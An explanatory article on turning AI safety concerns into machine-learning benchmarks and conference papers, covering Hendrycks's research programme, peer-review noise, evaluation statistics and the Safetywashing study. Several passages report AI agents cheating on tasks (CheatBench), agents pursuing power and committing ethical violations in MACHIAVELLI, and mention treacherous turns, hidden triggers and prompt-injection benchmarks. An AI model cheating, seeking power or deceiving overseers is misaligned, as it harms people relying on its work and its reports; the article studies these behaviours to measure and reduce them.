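# Writing AI safety research for the machine-learning field: benchmarks, baselines and conference papers

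## Why safety researchers were urged to write for the machine-learning field

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds most of these systems. Its practitioners run a training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on examples, rather than writing rules for it to follow. Much early safety work was mathematical or philosophical, and machine-learning researchers rarely read it. From 2021, Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and several collaborators urged safety researchers to adopt the practices of machine learning, including submitting papers to its conferences.

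### How machine learning judges progress

Progress in machine learning mostly means a better score on a shared test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with what they show. A researcher trains a model on some of the photographs and then has it label others. The metric (the measure of performance) is accuracy, the share of photographs the model labels correctly. A new method gets attention by beating a baseline, which is the score of a simple or existing method on the same test. Because everyone uses the same photographs and scoring rule, laboratories can compare results to a fraction of a percentage point without coordinating.

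Researchers usually post the paper online as a preprint, before it is reviewed, and submit it to a conference. Conferences matter more than journals in this field, and the main general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran NeurIPS in 2021, describe that year's review process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Reviewers did not know who had written a paper. Nearly every paper received at least three reviews, and its authors had a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and a more senior "area chair" recommended a decision. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, about a quarter. By 2025 submissions had reached 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

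### Three founding texts

The first statement of the programme appeared in September 2021. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted the work that safety needs into four areas:

- Robustness: building systems that withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign, and also has to know that a stop sign printed on a shirt does not count.
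- Monitoring: spotting hazards in time. This covers detecting unusual inputs, getting models to report their own uncertainty accurately and honestly, and finding hidden functions inside them.
- Alignment: giving models objectives that match human values. In one boat-racing game, a trained agent piled up points by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.
- Systemic safety: reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to find software vulnerabilities or to improve the forecasts that political leaders rely on.

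Hendrycks and colleagues gave a motivation for each problem and then listed research directions, many of which amount to requests for a new benchmark or test environment. They also gave three reasons why the work was urgent. An older report for the US Department of Defense had found that about 75% of the decisions that determine a system's safety are made early in its development. Engineering practice for ordinary software works poorly for models whose behaviour comes from learned parameters. Competition pushes companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The four-way division caught on to some degree. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it to introduce AI safety and notes that it is broader than the earlier list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

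In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave to work with him, turned the programme into a strategy in a series of forum posts on what they called Pragmatic AI Safety. It rests on three pillars. Safety research should follow the precedents of machine-learning research. It should avoid making AI systems more capable as a side effect. And it should attend to institutions, incentives and safety culture as well as to the technology. They offered it as a complement to existing approaches, not a replacement. The first pillar comes down to six precedents:

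1. Researchers break long-term goals into microcosms, meaning small, tractable problems that keep the important features of a larger one. A wind tunnel is a microcosm of a bicycle race.
2. Many people work on these subproblems at once and build on each other's results.
3. Objective measurements settle what a contribution is worth.
4. The field spreads its effort over a portfolio of priorities.
5. Authors have to convince anonymous reviewers.
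6. Success depends on a long track record.

The last of these sits awkwardly with a plan to bring in large numbers of newcomers, who have no record to show.

The third text dropped the earlier reticence about extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote for researchers who want to know whether their work bears on existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They borrowed a formula from the study of industrial accidents:

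Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using milder chemicals, exposure by moving away from the town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In this scheme, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety addresses all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines": a system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. For most products, further nines eventually stop being worth the money, but Hendrycks and Mazeika deny that this holds for a catastrophe nobody can recover from.

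They also rejected the demand that every project show directly how its results would avert a disaster. They argued that accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes, so a benchmark contributes if it shifts a field's norms or makes a safety feature easier to adopt. This is a reasonable reading of accident research, but it makes the claim "this benchmark reduces existential risk" hard to refute. Perhaps for that reason, they attached "x-risk sheets", a form on which researchers explain how their own paper connects to existential risk.

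### The argument for recruiting the field

Hendrycks made the case most bluntly in a 2021 comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. The 2021 paper lists many problems, any of which would leave systems unsafe if unsolved, and he thought that solving them all would take thousands of researchers. The existing community, much of it tied to effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good), was far too small. He proposed that over a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety.

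Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2% of them safety-related, or fewer than fifty of those accepted. The target of a third would have meant nearly 800. He gave no calculation for that target, only the comparison that people should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

Why would so many people come? Here the argument turns on how the field works. Hendrycks and Woodside held that machine-learning researchers are very good at improving almost any property of a system once somebody has defined it, made it tractable and attached rewards to it. A metric reveals small gains, and small gains add up across hundreds of groups. Judgments by human raters are slower, dearer and noisier, which is why they wanted automatic scores wherever possible. They pointed to computer vision, where decades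 of treating image recognition as applied mathematics achieved less than researchers later did by tinkering with neural networks and checking the score. (Other safety researchers dispute that safety is this kind of problem.)

Methods in machine learning become obsolete suddenly. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, replaced almost everything in language processing from before 2018, and the 2012 network AlexNet did much the same to earlier vision techniques. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be in use, but could have built a dataset or trained people who would be professors by 2022, with students of their own. This seems right about people but is less certain for datasets, since even a well-made benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top of it.

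Hendrycks therefore wrote that he would try to recruit researchers by offering interesting problems and making safety work a source of prestige, "rather than try to win over the community with alignment philosophy arguments." He expected people to join gradually, starting from risks they already recognised, because a field that would not deal with present failures was unlikely to deal with unfamiliar ones. He also told the alignment community to stop sneering at work on near-term problems and to welcome able researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or internet forums.

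These arguments assume that safety will come from a rapid accumulation of incremental improvements, and Hendrycks stated this assumption openly. If safety depends instead on a few conceptual advances that nobody yet knows how to turn into benchmarks, a thousand more researchers trying to raise scores will help much less.

### What the 2021 paper left unsaid

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* does not use the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across the board). Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that research confined to AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics, and that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit, or written "permanent catastrophe", to avoid needless dismissal. In a 2022 post Hendrycks and Woodside repeated that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive. The same problems therefore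 had two sets of reasons, one for each readership:

| Problem | Reasons in the 2021 paper | Reasons Hendrycks gave safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Warns operators of hazards; catches novel misuse | Helps detect engineered microbes and deceptive or rogue AI |
| Honest outputs | Lets people know when to trust a model | Helps avoid a "treacherous turn", where an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to |
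| Hidden functions | Stops an attacker planting a secret trigger, such as a piece of jewellery that fools a face-recognition lock | Practice at finding latent, sudden changes in behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | Protects the computers that AI systems run on | Keeps powerful models from spreading through theft |

Calling this deception would be too strong. The paper states an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", discusses models that might hide their behaviour from monitors, and rates problems in an appendix by how far progress would reduce permanent catastrophes. Hendrycks also published the fuller motive himself. The wording got the paper read by people who would have stopped at the first mention of extinction, and they could judge most of the problems on their ordinary merits.

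Leaving out the safety motivation for a problem affects which research people choose to do. Researchers who take up adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them, can spend years on imperceptible changes to photographs. They would probably pick a different version of the problem if they knew that the larger worry is a powerful AI exploiting errors in the objective it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues did make this connection, but in the alignment section, well away from the pages on robustness. Reviewers also cannot judge whether a benchmark serves its purpose if its makers have not stated that purpose.

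The audience may no longer need such handling, because the subject is no longer taboo. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that a researcher's resignation post accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" had drawn more than 110 million views, and that lawmakers and investors were now concerned with the probabilities leading researchers put on catastrophe, often 10% or 20%. The worry also extends beyond a fringe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gives a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar.

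However, researchers can think a disaster is possible without it being their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest concern, and it was not among the top ten concerns. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, though this may be because worried people read more about safety. These findings don't measure how reviewers score papers, but they suggest that an author can now name existential risk plainly in an introduction and should still expect many readers to judge the paper on whether its technical problem interests them apart from that risk.

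### The trouble with conference review

Hendrycks and Woodside did not think conference review worked well. They wrote that best-paper awards mean very little, and that reviewers favour theory and complicated methods over simple methods that work. Their main evidence was an experiment at NeurIPS 2014, where the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Hendrycks and Woodside reported that each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from purely random decisions.

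Those figures need correcting. They come from *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), a blog post from the week of the results. The committees had disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, so each had accepted 21 or 22 that the other rejected. Price assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of the 166, or 37 to 38 papers, which gave a disagreement rate of roughly 57%. The organisers later published the full counts. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) shows that the committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with 22 in common, so each rejected about half of the other's choices. If they had chosen at random at that acceptance rate, each would have rejected about 74%. The sample is small, with a standard error of around eight percentage points, so 57% is within the uncertainty, but the observed figure is 50%.

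The result held up when Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the first accepted. The committees agreed even less on honours. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of all papers, close to the 23% and 26% in the two experiments. It found no robust trend over time.

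One rejection is therefore weak evidence against a safety paper. In 2021, about 15% of rejected papers would have been accepted by a different committee. Acceptance is also only weak evidence in a paper's favor. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the review scores of accepted papers and their citations seven years later, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

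That result fits Hendrycks and Woodside's defence of peer review. They valued it for setting a minimum standard of technical competence and for giving young researchers frank criticism, which they seldom hear from people who know them. They also thought that authors write better papers when they expect a hostile reader. They wrote that review, like democracy, is better than the alternatives. The alternative they had in mind was "trial by upvote", the practice on the forums where much safety research appears and where readers' votes decide what gets seen. They had no figures on how consistent those votes are, so their preference rests on argument. The stronger part of that argument is that forum voters tend to share the author's assumptions about AI risk, while an anonymous reviewer may hold none of them and must still find the experiment convincing.

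## Turning a safety concern into a benchmark and a paper

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, set out a procedure for building benchmarks in the Center's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Woodside helped draft in 2022. He treats a benchmark's qualities as factors that multiply, so a dataset on an important problem can still go unused because nobody can get the code to run. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so a benchmark has difficulty recovering from a poor start.

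MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of power-seeking and unethical behaviour, is an example of the procedure. Alexander Pan, Hendrycks, Woodside and colleagues presented it at ICML in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works and reruns its baselines. The figures below come from that rerun.

### Finding a small version of the problem

The hardest step is turning a vague worry into something a program can score. Hendrycks advises spending time with the researchers who will use the benchmark, collecting the phrases they use for the fuzzy concept, and asking how many of those phrases a proposed test covers. He also suggests keeping several ideas around, because most won't be ready and an advance elsewhere can make one feasible. Collecting the data is mostly routine work. People who confuse it with designing the benchmark end up paying annotators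 to develop an idea that was never going to work.

MACHIAVELLI grew out of the worry that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to acquire power, since power helps with most goals. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside counted only a handful of people working on models that avoid unnecessary power. They thought the problem might be awkward to study because it involves sequences of decisions, which machine learning handled less well than single predictions. Text games made the problem manageable. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list, and the choice affects what happens next. These games keep the goal, the sequence of decisions and the incentive to gain power, but leave out nearly everything else about acting in the world.

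A microcosm is flawed if bad behaviour in it has an innocent explanation. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Hendrycks's group, gives AI agents (models that act through software tools) difficult assignments and planted opportunities to cheat. An earlier chess test had told agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms" without making clear whether they could get help from a chess engine. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the prompt asked agents to demonstrate chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. Some of what the earlier test counted as cheating was probably a reasonable reading of the instructions.

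### Gathering varied data

Hendrycks wants data that differ in many ways, so that a method can't get far by exploiting one quirk. A random number generator adds little variety because it can produce endless arithmetic problems that all share one structure, whereas word problems written by people also differ in structure. A dataset that a short program could generate has less variety than its size suggests. He recommends searching the internet thoroughly before spending millions on new data.

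MACHIAVELLI has 134 games, with titles such as *Werewolves: Haven Rising* and *Metahuman Inc.*, and more than 572,000 scenes. Labels on the actions record game points and achievements, plus three kinds of harm:

- Power: gains in physical energy, money, influence over others' well-being, and social standing. The score adds up all four over the scenes of a playthrough and then averages across playthroughs.
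- Ethical violations: the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a moral rule. There are thirteen types, including deception, theft, killing and spying.
- Disutility: the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off.

Adding energy to money requires an exchange rate between the two, and people could reasonably disagree about what it should be.

### Choosing the score

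Hendrycks recommends using the field's usual metric unless you have a very good reason not to. Accuracy is popular because everyone knows what 0% and 100% mean, whereas few people could say what a cross-entropy loss of 1.8 means (cross-entropy measures how much probability a model gave to the right answers). A score also needs a floor, such as random guessing, and a ceiling, because researchers avoid a task if they suspect that nobody can improve on the current result. Scoring should be automatic, since human raters are expensive and academics need ethics approval to use them. Hendrycks also takes a continuing need for human raters as a sign that the benchmark's makers haven't worked out what good performance is.

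In MACHIAVELLI the labels already exist, so a program only has to add them up. Points are given as a percentage of those available in the game, and harm is scored on a scale where an agent choosing at random gets 100. Mujtaba and colleagues ran an "oracle" agent that used the true labels to avoid killing, and it still scored 30 for killing. Presumably some scenes offer no harmless option, so an agent can't reach zero and nobody knows the best attainable score.

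Hendrycks insists most on reporting one headline number. He calls the reluctance to average across unlike subcategories "a very bad idea", because people can't remember a dozen figures and won't use a benchmark that requires them to. Without an average, two papers can each claim the best result by pointing to different rows of a table, though an average does hide a good deal. CheatBench follows this advice by weighting ten categories equally and reporting one overall cheating rate, which is lowest for Claude Opus 5.5 (11.2%) and highest for Grok 4.7 (77.9%). MACHIAVELLI doesn't follow it, and the main results table in the 2025 rerun has nineteen rows.

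Models should also score poorly on a new benchmark at first. If they already get 90%, researchers assume there is little left to do, so Hendrycks tells benchmark builders to remove the parts that current systems have solved. This attracts people to the problem, but the first score is then low partly because the builders kept what models fail at, so researchers should not quote it as an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

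### Running the baselines

A benchmark paper should include a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it. Beating the baseline shows that progress is possible, and developing the method makes the authors use their own software. If nothing they try beats the baseline, the task may be too hard or the score too noisy.

Pan and colleagues compared several agents with random play. One used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which choices earned points. Another was the same agent with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts from the text whether an action is harmful. The agent estimates the future points each action will bring, a value called *Q*. During training, the conscience subtracts a penalty from *Q* whenever predicted harm passes a threshold, so harmful actions appear to earn fewer points. Pan and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to play, with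 and without an instruction to behave ethically.

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated this on ten of the thirty test games, with the much weaker LLaMA 2 in place of GPT-4:

| Agent | Points (% of available) | Power | Disutility | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Same, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
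| LLaMA 2 | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| LLaMA 2, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

Training for points more than doubled the score and raised every kind of harm by 60–80%. Some of the added harm may come from agents getting further into the stories, since the harm scores are totals. Adding the conscience then removed about nine-tenths of the extra harm and lowered reward by only two percentage points, so the trade-off was milder than the benchmark's premise might suggest. The LLaMA 2 results are less informative because those agents barely outplayed random choice and were too weak at pursuing goals to show whether they would do so ruthlessly. All of these agents are long obsolete, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

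Mujtaba and colleagues proposed a method that steers a trained agent without retraining it. At a middle setting, violations fell to about 100, slightly fewer than with the artificial conscience, but points fell to 15.6. They say their method achieves better alignment than earlier ones. Whether it is better overall depends on how many points a violation is worth, and MACHIAVELLI has no headline number that combines the two.

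### Releasing code that other people can run

Hendrycks asks for clean, documented code that needs little training to use. He warns against software packages that some companies ban for security reasons, and against tasks that combine language, vision and reinforcement learning, since few researchers know all three.

MACHIAVELLI's release partly succeeded by this standard. Mujtaba and colleagues could download and use the original conscience model. However, each reinforcement-learning agent took several hours to train per game, so they used ten test games instead of thirty. This means their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, which defeats much of the purpose of a shared test.

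For today's agents, the code also has to hold the harness constant. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's harness to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Rankings on a leaderboard that mixed harnesses would therefore partly reflect differences between the harnesses.

### Are a few thousand examples enough?

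Hendrycks wants a benchmark to detect a one-point improvement reliably, and says this usually takes at least a few thousand test examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas needed to check this. They assume the test items are a random sample of all the questions that could have been asked. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 3,000 items and accuracy near 50%, that is 0.9 points. If two models answer separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. A gap has to be about twice its standard error to pass the usual 95% test, so a one-point gap would not pass.

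The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same items, because an easy batch of questions then helps both equally. Only the items on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. If they disagree on a share *d* of the *n* items and the gap is *g*, the standard error is √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*). With 5% disagreement and a one-point gap, this comes to 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect the gap.

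But 5% is a demanding assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a same-item comparison is usually close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 3,000 items that is 0.9 points again, which corresponds to disagreement on about a quarter of the items. The last column below applies Miller's sample-size formula to each case:

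| Comparison near 50% accuracy | Standard error with 3,000 items | Smallest gap that passes the 95% test | Items needed to catch a one-point gap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | about 39,000 |
| Same items, typical pair of models | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | about 20,000 |
| Same items, 5% disagreement | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | about 3,900 |

So the advice is roughly right for comparing a model with a slightly changed version of itself item by item, but wrong for a leaderboard of unrelated models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

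Asking each question several times and averaging the results is easier than writing 20,000 questions. It helps a lot because, as Wang found, the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging and comparing models on the same questions together cut the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang only studied tests with right and wrong answers, so the improvement on a safety benchmark could be different.

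A large item count can also make a benchmark seem more precise than it is. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, aren't independent, and Miller found that allowing for this can triple the standard error. MACHIAVELLI's 572,000 scenes come from 134 stories, and a result on its test set uses at most thirty games. CheatBench is open about its small size, and one of its comparisons used between eleven and twenty examples per task. That is plenty to separate 11% from 78%, but the two-point gap between Kimi K3 (70%) and GPT-6 Sol (72%) means very little.

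### Do people use safety benchmarks?

The Center for AI Safety tried to increase the supply of safety benchmarks with SafeBench, a prize competition that opened in March 2024 with funding from Schmidt Sciences. The center reported the results in a 2025 newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Nearly a hundred entries were judged on how clearly they assessed safety, how beneficial progress on them would be, and how easy they were to score. Three won first prizes of $50,000 and five won second prizes of $20,000. The first prizes went to Cybench, which tests hacking skill; AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read; and BackdoorLLM, which tests attacks that plant secret triggers in models.

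The newsletter reports outside use of only one winner, Cybench, which the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used to evaluate leading models. Cybench has forty tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point gain isn't possible. Its users mainly wanted to know whether a model could do something dangerous, and forty realistic tasks are enough to test that. They weren't looking for a score that researchers could raise gradually, and a higher score on Cybench means that a model is better at hacking. The best-documented success therefore lends little support to the idea that benchmarks draw researchers into improving safety step by step.

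For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues held hour-long interviews between November 2025 and January 2026 with five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them then working in industry. The developers hoped that others would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but often didn't know whether anyone did. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry made their own safety decisions without published benchmarks, relying instead on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

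Interviews with five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't show how common any of this is. Their benchmarks also covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, on which companies have plenty of user data. No such data exists on AI seizing power, so a published test may matter more for that risk. But the interviews show that people can follow much of the advice when making a benchmark and still have no evidence that it had any influence.

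### Whether to update a benchmark

Hendrycks advises against frequent updates and says a benchmark should be designed never to need them, because if the test changes, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model. He wants the benchmark's creators to maintain the research area instead, by continuing to publish good work on it, so that methods exploiting the benchmark's quirks don't become the norm. He accepts that researchers will eventually solve a benchmark without solving the underlying problem, and will then need a new benchmark.

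Benchmarks can saturate quickly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The exact share is uncertain because their index treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so a 3,000-item benchmark counts as about 55 items. When they used the full number, the ordering of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band. They also found that expert-written tests took longer to saturate and that keeping test data private made little difference, though the second finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

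Leaks are a more direct threat to comparability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants, on 20 general benchmarks. After answering one question, some models wrote out other test questions and their answers, even though these weren't in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a typo. Its average score across all the benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when leaked items earned no credit. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems anyway, but the original ranking is unreliable.

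Those were tests of ability. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of filters that detect attacks on language models, provides a smaller example for safety. One widely used filter scored a perfect 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.0 on 200 unseen examples. The study attributes this to memorisation. Because the score was exactly zero, the new examples may also have differed in kind, but either way the perfect score did not predict how the filter would perform on other data.

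The developers in the interview study raised leaks and saturation even though the interviewers had tried to steer them towards other subjects. One developer considers a test question valid only until someone else sees it, so he or she gives each dataset an estimated expiry date and updates it regularly. The other four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. Li and colleagues attribute this to cost and a lack of incentive.

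Freezing a benchmark keeps scores comparable only while its questions stay out of training data. After a leak, scores from before and after no longer measure the same thing. A sensible compromise is to keep each version unchanged, replace it on a schedule with a numbered successor built from new questions, and run a few models on both so that readers can relate the two sets of scores. This takes money and staff for years after the paper appears, and conferences give little credit for it.

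## Showing that a safety result is not just a more capable model

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become more capable in general. For example, a company may train a larger model, find that it answers more questions correctly on a truthfulness test, and announce progress on truthfulness without having done any safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika, proposes a rule for distinguishing safety progress from general capability gains.

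### Measuring both effects

Researchers should first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, then how it affects general capabilities such as reasoning, prediction and planning. Accuracy on ImageNet or points in Atari games can stand in for these capabilities. Researchers can claim progress only if the balance between safety and capabilities improves. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. The goal is differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what more capable models would have brought anyway.

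A gain in safety that comes from greater capability doesn't always count as a safety result, because the same capability can also increase other risks. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause an accident, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

Hendrycks and Woodside use anomaly detection as their running example. In this task, a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. The usual metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could raise AUROC just by building a better classifier. But Hendrycks and Woodside noted that the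 trend reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect ImageNet accuracy, which would still leave about one pair in eight in the wrong order. That figure is an extrapolation, but some existing methods already detected anomalies much better than the trend predicted, with almost no change in accuracy.

If a method changes the safety score by Δ*s* and the capability score by Δ*c*, and safety rises by β points per point of capability among ordinary models, the method's differential gain is Δ*s* − βΔ*c*. Suppose accuracy measures capability, AUROC measures safety, and β is 0.5. A method that adds two points of accuracy and one point of AUROC has a differential gain of zero, because it only follows the trend among ordinary models. One that adds two points of accuracy and four of AUROC has a differential gain of three. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a ratio is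 undefined when capabilities don't change, which is the case they prefer.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into three parts:

- Accuracy: the model's beliefs are correct.
- Calibration: the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Honesty: the model says what it believes.

Accuracy is plainly a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

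### X-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika built the rule into their x-risk sheets. Each sheet has seven questions to answer in writing and eight checkboxes. Authors explain how the work would reduce existential risk and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They tick a box if the results are fragile, or if the method trades off against economic usefulness. They then argue that the work helps safety more than capabilities, and name one way it might speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer.

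Researchers assess their own work, which is an obvious weakness. One of the sample sheets covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text games with moral labels that Hendrycks and Mazeika had helped build. In it, the team acknowledges that it made a popular software library generate text faster, and that this contributes to capabilities research. But the team did not tick the box that lists "efficiency" among general capabilities, arguing that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This is a fair argument, though another team could make it about a much larger contribution.

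There is little evidence that the sheets spread. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) has one, but Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote it. In the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained their relation to existential risk, but the offer doesn't show whether researchers kept writing such explanations afterwards.

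### The Safetywashing study

The sheet deals with one paper at a time. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study on which Hendrycks was senior author, applied the same idea to the benchmarks themselves. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting an improvement in general capabilities as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that all 12 are on the same scale.
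2. Extract the first principal component. This is the set of 12 weights, with squares summing to one, that makes the weighted total of the scores vary as much as possible across models. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
3. Orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of the models. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

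Ren and colleagues ran this analysis separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one score per model captures most of the differences between models on these 12 tests.

An invented example shows how the last step works. Rank five models from 1 (least capable) to 5 (most capable), and rank them the same way on two safety tests:

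| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank, first test | Safety rank, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. On the first test only B and C are out of place, each by one, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The safety ranking could almost have been predicted from capabilities alone. On the second test the gaps are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, so Σ*d*² = 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More capable models do slightly worse, but five models are far too few for this to show a real relationship, since about a third of all possible orderings would give −0.3 or lower.

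### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two of their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The chat-model results were:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
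| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Overseeing stronger models | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Older text attacks | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 81.5%; 65.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ Ambiguous | 33.2%; 28.5%; −37.3% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
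| Telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Withholding knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the tested benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction is hard to tell from zero, so the bias results and most of the jailbreak results are best read as showing no clear relationship with capability.

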